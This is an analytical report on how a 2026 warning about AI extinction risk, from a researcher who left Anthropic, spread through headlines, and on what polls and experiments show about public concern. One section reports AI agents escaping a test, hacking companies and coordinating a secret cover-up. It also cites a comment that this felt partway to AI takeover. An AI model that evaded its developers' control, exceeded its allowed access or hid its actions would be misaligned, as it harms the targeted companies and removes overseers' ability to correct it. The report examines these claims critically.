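| One-sentence letter, May 2023 | The signatories | None given | None given |
| Coxon's thread, 8 September 2026 | "The people building AI" | None given | By the end of the decade |
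| Hubinger's reply, the same evening | His own | More than 10% | By September 2036 |
| Marks's post, the same evening | AI developers | None given | The next few years |
| Coxon on TMZ Live, 11 September | His own | 10%, if companies do not change course | By September 2036 |

The Wall Street Journal published a story within hours. The Free Press Journal in Mumbai had a report online by 9 a.m. local time, about three and a half hours after the thread appeared. The next day, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that current AI was no threat to civilisation but that the speed of its improvement frightened him, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). On the BBC's Newsnight that evening, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

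Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 10 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon had rejected the warning.

President Trump's dismissals became harsher over a few days. At first he said he had no concerns about extinction and that his priority was to stay ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. On 13 September Trump attributed such warnings to "negative" forces (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026). A day later he called the risks a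 "hoax" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also said that the only guardrails AI needed were a smart president and the United States. By 15 September he was calling himself the "Hoax Buster", and Basu (*I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026) wrote that Trump had made the debate personal. Two weeks later, Amodei was among the AI executives at the White House for a meeting with Trump.

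Trump first ranked the danger below competition with China, and a person could agree with that while accepting Hubinger's 10% estimate. Calling the warning a "hoax" is different because it implies that the people giving it did not mean it.

### What the headlines kept and lost

Headlines largely kept the word "could", including those in Axios, Fortune, CBS News and the gossip site Radar. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) also kept it and gave no date. One reason may be that Coxon's wording was already short and dramatic, so editors could quote it and would gain nothing by making it stronger.

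The attribution to colleagues was lost more easily. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, explained accurately in the Free Press Journal that Coxon was describing the beliefs of people in the industry, but the headline put the quotation next to his name, so it read as his own forecast. South First's *'AI could kill us all by the end of the decade'* (2026) did the same. In the text of its 9 September story, TMZ went further. It presented the belief that AI "could" do this as Coxon's own and added a condition, "without regulation", that was not in the sentence it quoted. The Inquirer (2026) kept both "could" and the attribution.

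The attribution was the qualifier that showed what type of evidence the warning rested on. Without it, a reader who sees only "AI could kill us all" cannot tell whether the claim is based on an experiment, a calculation or the opinions of people in one industry. The press office in the harvest example made the same kind of cut when it removed "in one model".

Some headlines also changed "by the end of the decade" to "by 2030". Radar did so in *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (Gura, 2026). Fortune's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) has "by 2030" in the headline on the page, but not in the version that appears when people share the link. "By 2030" is a fair paraphrase, but it is firmer, and some readers will take it to mean before 2030 begins. Critics can also quote the date back if nothing has happened by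 then.

A worse confusion arose between "the end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade", which end about six years apart. Axios opened its story by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036 and he gave no figure for 2030. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as AI improves. A reader who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage would therefore think the risk by 2030 was more than twice as high as Hubinger's estimate implies.

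The most misleading headline is probably TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). In the interview, Coxon gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years if AI companies did not get things under control. TMZ introduced this estimate as "just how much time we have left", although it leaves a 90% chance that extinction will not happen in that time.

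Some retellings changed the meaning of the warnings. PBS News Hour titled its coverage of a thread by Coxon *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), but Coxon had said that people at Anthropic understood the risks well and carried on because they feared a less careful rival would get there first. The day after the thread, the computer scientist Cal Newport presented Hubinger's estimate as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) added the word "imminent", although Axios had stressed that nobody was calling the threat imminent and Coxon had told CNN that today's systems were not dangerous in that way.

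Hardly any headlines mentioned the hopeful part of the thread, where Coxon wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" between companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stated his position precisely. He had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, but not fake.

In the harvest example, the word "could" was lost in the last step, from platform to conversation. Forlini saw something similar when a friend, an arts reporter, asked their group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". That is a single message, and the friend may have been half joking. These headlines are also a selection, so they show which changes occurred but not how common each was.

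### Views, job titles and equity

The reported view counts for Coxon's post differ mostly because writers checked at different times. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, gave 104 million views on the afternoon of 9 September, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave more than 115 million the same day. Forlini gave more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, about 44 hours after Coxon posted. Sharma's resignation in February had reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, and Leike's reached 6.1 million in total.

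Lichtenberg is wrong to equate the number of views with "over 100 million accounts", because X can count the same user more than once. Views also don't measure agreement. When Marcus copied Hubinger's post into his newsletter, the post had 37.2 million views and about 68,000 likes, reposts and replies combined, or fewer than two for every thousand views.

Lichtenberg stresses that the huge audience doesn't make Coxon more credible than Sharma or Hinton, and offers two explanations for its size. Opposition to data centres had grown during 2026, so more people were ready to think badly of AI companies. An availability cascade may also have started almost by accident, for example because of which accounts reposted the thread first. Forlini adds that OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a test and hacked another company, which gave people a concrete example. All three explanations are plausible,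 but nobody can test how much each one contributed.

Coxon's length of service caused needless confusion. He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months. Marcus reports that Coxon had earlier spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, which fits Coxon's own total of three years at the two companies. Marcus also found false claims circulating about Coxon's time at Anthropic, possibly copied from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

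Writers described Coxon's and Hubinger's rank differently depending on what they thought of the warning. TMZ, Radar and Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower", while the science writer Philip Ball wrote "junior researcher" and PJ Media wrote "some guy no one had ever heard of". Hopkins's headline described Hubinger as Coxon's "safety chief", though Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment science. Ball called both of them "mere foot soldiers". When a warning rests on someone's word, changing that person's job title makes the warning stronger or weaker, much as choosing "will" or "might" does.

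The word "whistleblower" overstates what Coxon did, because it suggests that he exposed wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that racing would force companies to cut corners later.

### Testimony instead of a study

Coxon's thread had no underlying paper to serve as a baseline. Like Carl Sagan with nuclear winter, he was a researcher publicizing his own warning, but other scientists could check Sagan's published calculations. Axios called the Anthropic researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

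The thread's first claim was that people building AI believe it could cause extinction, which others can check by asking them. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it publicly under their own names, and Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies who sounded increasingly worried. This is far better support than most viral posts get, but it doesn't show how many employees hold the belief, since those who disagree had less reason to reply. Marks wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned, but gave no figures. Broader surveys of AI researchers have asked about extinction directly, though the answers depend heavily on the wording.

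The second claim was that the belief is correct, and colleagues' agreement supports this claim much less. Hubinger and Marks work at the same company and presumably draw on many of the same results and discussions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They may also know things that outsiders do not, because they see models before release. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much of their worry comes from this knowledge and how much comes from working in the same place.

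### Reasons for alarm, and reasons for doubt

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argues that the alarm was justified, citing events rather than credentials. According to Futrelle, OpenAI reported in late July that some of its AI agents had escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. A 91-page report from an outside investigation of the OpenAI incident found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and an attempted cover-up on message boards they had secretly built. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

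These incidents are the strongest evidence behind the September warnings, because they show AI systems evading their developers' control and working together to hide it, but they are not a basis for calculating a probability of extinction. Futrelle concedes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, and Cotra's 50% is an impression of progress along a path of unknown length. The Daily Wire objected that most critical infrastructure, such as the systems that run nuclear power plants, is physically separated from the internet, and accused Coxon and Cooper of ignoring this to spread fear. The separation does hinder present-day hackers, but Coxon was warning about future systems and had said on the same programme that current ones did not threaten civilisation.

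Marcus (2026) takes a middle position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He writes that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and that some companies sincerely believe the warning. He also defended Coxon against claims that Coxon was a Democratic operative. But he argues that technical skill doesn't make someone an expert on how wars or societies work, and says he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. He also thinks that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the AI companies richer.

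This response fits the record better than the others because it separates what insiders believe from whether they are right. Its weak point is the full headline, which denies that AI is "going to kill all humans by 2030", a stronger claim than anything Coxon or Hubinger wrote. Someone who puts the chance at 10% by 2036 would still expect people to be alive in 2030. Marcus's best argument, that killing everyone would be extremely hard, also has less force against the "similarly bad outcomes" in Marks's version, because a permanent loss of human control would not require killing everyone.

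Marcus and Hubinger agree more than the headline suggests. Marcus writes that none of the safety research these campaigners sponsored has solved the core problem, and Hubinger had said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve it.

### Sales, distraction and the press

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, says he thinks an extinction warning can be sincere and still sell the product. Investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history, he argues, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings. Serazio also points out that the 2023 pause letter made a similar plea, and that hundreds of billions of dollars more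 went into AI afterwards.

Coxon's finances are evidence against the cruder claim that insiders exaggerate to get rich. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation of that company. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which Axios reported in its article but not in its headline about a whistleblower who "gave up his equity". None of this contradicts Serazio's claim, because he writes that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

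His version depends on fear attracting customers or investors, and he offers little evidence that it does. Investment has grown since 2023, but that could have happened despite the warnings, since AI systems also became far more useful. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If the threat of extinction were good advertising, one might expect the companies' own advertisements to hint at it. The warnings also created problems for the industry, including new demands in Washington for regulation. An established company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, as critics told Axios, but a pause like the one Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to legislate would be harder to profit from.

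In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, Ball (2026) objects to the choice of subject. He argues that the industry has imposed the story of machines that could destroy humanity, and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. The audience, he says, then argues about percentages and never asks why these people get to define the problem. His example is the Newsnight presenter whose only response to Hinton's endorsement of the 10% figure was "Wow. Oh my god."

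He is right that Coxon's warning was old and that many outlets repeated it without examining it. But within a week Axios called the warnings impossible to appraise, Forlini complained that Coxon offered "no proof", and Marcus questioned Coxon's expertise. Hinton is also an awkward example of industry control, since he left Google to speak more freely.

If the industry chooses the subject, harms that already exist may get less attention. The technology journalist Karl Bode argues this more directly in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), saying that the panic hides a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators who should protect the public from companies. Such crowding out is plausible, since Bryce and colleagues found that COVID-19 pushed other health risks out of the news. Yet attention to ordinary harms may have helped Coxon's warning spread, if Lichtenberg is right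 about data centres. Counting stories about AI and jobs, bias or electricity bills before and after 8 September would help show whether coverage of these harms fell. Experiments have also tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

Bode's main charge is that media dependent on advertising amplified an unsubstantiated claim from people without the credentials to make it. The headlines that presented a belief as a forecast, or a probability as a countdown, support this charge, but several restrained reports do not. Among them is PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which described AI's "potential to elude human control".

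Bode also exaggerated the claim he was attacking. He wrote that Coxon expected software to "gain full human-level awareness" and that Hubinger had estimated the chance of it becoming sentient and killing everyone. In the passages the news stories quote, Coxon describes systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources, and Hubinger refers to AI killing all humans. Neither mentions awareness, and an AI system would not need to be conscious to do what they describe. Bode correctly wrote that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, but left out the years at OpenAI.

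### Whether somebody planned it

PJ Media, a conservative website, treated the speed of the reaction as suspicious. In *The Birth of a Panic*, Thorne (2026) asks how one unknown researcher could have been "immediately everywhere" when better-known people had been raising concerns for years. Thorne concludes that this was no accident, and quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who calls nearly every recent moral panic "a politically funded operation". Trump's phrase "SICK conspiracy" expresses the same idea.

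Some of the evidence fits this account. TMZ reported that Coxon first planned only to quit, then decided he wanted his resignation to be useful by spreading on social media. Campaign groups do pay for AI warnings, such as the YouTube videos that ControlAI sponsors. According to the timestamps in X's post IDs, Coxon first posted at 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September, and Hubinger replied 83 minutes later.

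But an hour and a half is enough time for a colleague to see a thread and write three sentences. The first three posts that the Free Press Journal links to went up within two seconds of each other, so Coxon had written them in advance, as people usually do with a long thread. The newspapers that followed didn't need a briefing either, because the whole source was public and short enough to quote. An uncoordinated cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe would look just as sudden.

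Thorne counts climate change, COVID-19 and George Floyd among earlier waves of hysteria. A theory that covers all of these would fit almost any subject that dominated the news, so the amount of coverage is not evidence for it. Payments to Coxon, or drafts shared with reporters and legislators before 8 September, would be better evidence. Evidence of this kind, a leaked document, exposed the 1998 plan to raise doubts about climate science.

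## Opinion polls on catastrophic risk before and after heavy coverage

Five days after Jacob Coxon posted his warning, the polling company Public First began an online survey for Politico that asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). SmarterArticles (2026), in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, took this as evidence that the warnings had changed public opinion. A single poll can't show that, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

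To link public alarm to media coverage, researchers need answers to the same question from before and after the coverage, and a way to rule out other causes. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI record opinion only once, so researchers seldom have even the before-and-after answers.

### One question over three years

An exception is a question about extinction that the polling company YouGov has repeated since 2023. On 3 April that year, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It asked again in November (YouGov, 2023), in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs) and twice in 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

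| Date of interviews | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, although AI systems improved a great deal in that time. This fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, since the open letters were no longer news by then, but the polls alone can't show that fading coverage caused the fall. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain. The June poll has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the rise only just exceeds.

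After six years of asking Britons about the top threats to human survival, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point increase in the share who named AI. YouGov linked the increase to headlines about the one-sentence letter on extinction. The timing supports that, but millions of people had also tried ChatGPT for the first time that year.

YouGov ran the second April poll in the table to check the first. Critics had suggested that the first poll made people fearful, because earlier questions asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore removed one of those questions, moved the other to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people call an AI catastrophe impossible. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions seems to have made little difference.

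About two thirds of people were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI (46%). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine causes on the list, so some people in any such poll will probably express concern about whatever the pollster mentions.

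The same poll first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about extinction caused by AI. These answers are inconsistent, since extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI, but the surveys of AI researchers showed the same pattern. Naming AI as a cause in a poll may therefore slightly increase the alarm people report.

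### How wording changes the result

Other pollsters have asked about roughly the same outcome in different words. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many voters thought extinction likely. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about a threat to human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

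| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
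| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The apparent change in belief in an AI catastrophe between the October 2025 poll, at 53%, and Politico's, at 63%, depends on which of Politico's answers are counted. The 63% combines 17% who called the catastrophe "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a "moderate" one. Counting all three gives a rise of 10 points, but counting only the two stronger answers gives 37%, which is a fall of 16 points.

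Neither comparison is valid, because a risk can be significant without being likely. A 10% chance of extinction, for example, is a significant risk, even though extinction would probably not happen. Suppose 53% of people think AI will probably destroy humanity and another 10% put the chance at one in ten. The second group would answer "not likely" to the Yahoo question and "moderate risk" to Politico's. The headline figure would rise from 53% to 63% even if nobody changed their mind.

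The Argument's 27% is harder to reconcile with Yahoo's 53%, since both polls used the word "likely" and belief in extinction probably did not halve in seven months. Age may explain part of the gap, because registered voters are older than adults in general, and YouGov had found that people over 65 were half as likely as those under 30 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. "Destroy humanity" may also sound less final than "extinct", because a ruined civilisation could still have survivors. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, since people need only worry that some future system might pose a threat.

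The answer options also affect how much concern a poll finds. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 54% chose "cautious". Quinnipiac's scale didn't offer "cautious" as an answer, so cautious people probably called themselves somewhat concerned.

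Questions about policy have the same problem, because people who would prefer a slowdown have to choose something else if a poll doesn't offer one. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

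Adding arguments to a question may matter less. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. The plain version got 57% support, one describing the technology leaders' fears got 61%, and one that also gave the critics' reply got 60%. The version with the leaders' fears got 69% in the first poll, days earlier. With about 330 people per version, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 8-point gap. The pause letter may have been fresher in people's minds during the first poll, or the earlier questions may have had an effect after all.

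News stories about these polls also exaggerate. Android Central described the 53% who thought an AI catastrophe was at least somewhat likely as people who think AI "will destroy humanity one day". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) was about the Politico poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, as most do when they drive.

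### Changes that came before September

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good. By March 2026, the figures were 55% and 34%. At the end of September they were 53% and 34%, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. The share expecting more harm therefore rose 11 points in the year before March, then stayed about the same through the most intense coverage of AI extinction so far.

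This is the best before-and-after comparison available for September 2026, but it doesn't measure concern about catastrophic risk. Someone could come to fear human extinction by 2036 and still expect AI to be useful at work before then. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure for threats to human survival, so the 73% in September could reflect a recent rise or a long-standing opinion.

According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, and was also 52% by mid-2026. SmarterArticles describes this as a steady rise over the whole period, but the increase happened within the first two years.

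There are some signs of a more recent increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. The September headlines could explain an increase since the summer began, but the July reports of AI agents hacking companies could explain it equally well.

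### A new political divide

In 2023, Americans on the left and right were about equally worried that AI could cause human extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When YouGov asked that year about the end of the human race, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said they were concerned.

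By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried about AI ending humanity, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two polls were three years apart, so they can't show when concern rose among liberals. Concern among conservatives may also have varied between the polls, since concern in the whole population dipped to 36% during that time.

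Most of the divide between Democrats and Republicans seems to be older than President Trump's attacks on the "hoax". In Quinnipiac's March poll, six months before the attacks, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support, so the attacks may have had some effect. But although the two polls asked different questions, the gap was already almost as wide in March, so the attacks probably explain little of it.

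The start of the divide is harder to date. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. This need not contradict Quinnipiac's result five months later, because the size of the gap depends on which answers count as concern. Quinnipiac's gap shrinks from 21 points to 11 if "somewhat concerned" is included.

In the Politico poll, too, the parties differed less than the news about Trump might suggest. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and equal shares of the two groups called it almost certain. The gap was wider on a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in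 which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

People's reactions may also depend on who gives the warning. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. If that result holds generally, many warnings from AI executives would widen the gap between liberals and conservatives even if every newspaper reported them accurately.

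### Concern, priorities and action

People can believe a catastrophe is likely and still give it little weight when voting. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

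The Argument's headline describes these people as voters who "don't care", which overstates their answers. Someone who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still put the cost of living and healthcare first. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for most people until they see its effects in their own lives. A long-term risk may have no such effects until it is too late to prevent.

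SmarterArticles argues that Americans' belief in AI extinction isn't a real conviction, and offers two further pieces of evidence. The first is that AI wasn't among the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey, in which 61% worried a great deal about healthcare. But people could only rate the worries that Gallup listed, so AI's absence doesn't show how worried they were about it.

The second is a march through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026. About 300 people joined what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a small number for a cause that most people tell pollsters they support. However, the march was in Britain, six months before Coxon's resignation, so it can't show how Americans responded to the September coverage.

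People have also kept using AI as their opinion of it has worsened. The share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, in the same Quinnipiac polls that recorded growing expectations of harm. These trends can be consistent, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool but makes no noticeable difference to the chance of extinction.

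Voting is a better test, and Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Voters who feared AI had no obvious party to choose. In the survey that Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

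The clearest votes against the AI industry were on data centres. Opponents won nearly every ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes may have had little to do with fear of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people in March why they opposed a data centre in their community, 72% chose electricity costs and 64% chose water use. But the only other option was noise, so nobody could have chosen fear of AI itself.

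Polls can't detect the rarest responses. If one American adult in 100,000 were frightened enough to consider violence, that would be more than 2,000 people, yet a survey of 2,000 adults would almost certainly include none of them. If someone attacked an AI company, investigators would have to establish the motive from that person's words and actions, because a national rise in concern can't explain what one individual did.

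### Climate change and nuclear war over longer periods

On climate change, researchers have had more time to compare coverage with concern. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern from 2002 to 2010. Because the surveys worded their questions differently, the measure relies on changes in the answers to each repeated question. If one question goes from 40% to 44% and another from 60% to 66%, both indicate that concern rose by a tenth.

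They then compared this measure of concern with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, politicians' statements and votes, the work of campaign groups, and the economy. More coverage was associated with more concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy, which also had the largest effects on concern. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and new scientific information had very little.

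This suggests that the press partly passes on alarm, or calm, that begins in politics. The evidence is limited because it covers only nine years, or 36 quarters, and several of the possible causes tend to change together. Separating the causes is even harder for September 2026, when senators, a president and the heads of AI companies all responded to the warning within days. Any change in opinion that month could be a response to Coxon, to Trump or to Amodei.

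Concern can also remain high after a particular warning drops out of the news. Very few people in Paul Ingram's 2023 survey knew much about nuclear winter, yet nuclear weapons shared first place among the threats in YouGov's April 2023 poll. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, compared with 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. People can fear nuclear war without following research on nuclear winter, perhaps because they know what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

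### Asking the same people again

Most of the polls on AI use a new sample each time. A panel survey uses the same people each time, so it can detect smaller changes in opinion. With separate samples of 1,200 people and concern near 45%, a change has to exceed about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the same 1,200 people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, the threshold falls to about 2.2 points.

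A panel also shows which people changed their minds. Concern among conservatives of 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026 could mean that almost nobody did, or that a tenth of conservatives became worried while another tenth stopped worrying. Separate samples can't distinguish between the two. In the second case, the coverage might have alarmed some people and persuaded others that the subject was a hoax.

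The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that could serve as a baseline. In February and March 2026, 1,330 adults answered its questions about AI. The center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, apparently including 1,241 from its existing panel (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Both rounds ended before September. Another round with the same questions would let researchers compare people who had seen the extinction warnings with people who had not.

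Suppose concern about AI rose from 50% to 60% among people who had seen the warnings and from 40% to 45% among people who had not. Both groups lived through the summer's hacking incidents and the arrival of better AI systems, so researchers would subtract the second group's 5-point rise from the first group's 10-point rise and attribute the remaining 5 points to the warnings. This assumes that concern would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the warnings. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and their worry might have grown faster anyway.

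## Experiments on what alarming messages do to the people who read them

Experimenters can separate the effect of a warning from readers' existing worries by randomly choosing who reads it. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the message. But the experiments are less realistic than everyday exposure. In most of them, people read one short text on a screen and answered questions a few minutes later, whereas a real warning reaches people repeatedly, in several versions, along with their friends' opinions of it.

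### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often complain that AI extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

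Hoes and Gilardi gave three groups of participants five headlines each, along with the opening lines of each story. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

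The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for this. A value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
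| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

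If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, but the drop just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of ordinary harm, which makes sense if a frightening story about a technology lowers people's general opinion of it.

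The paper's title is more definite than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which does not rule out a small effect. Their figures for the third study imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in impact on the ten-point scale, which is compatible with a slight fall but not a large one.

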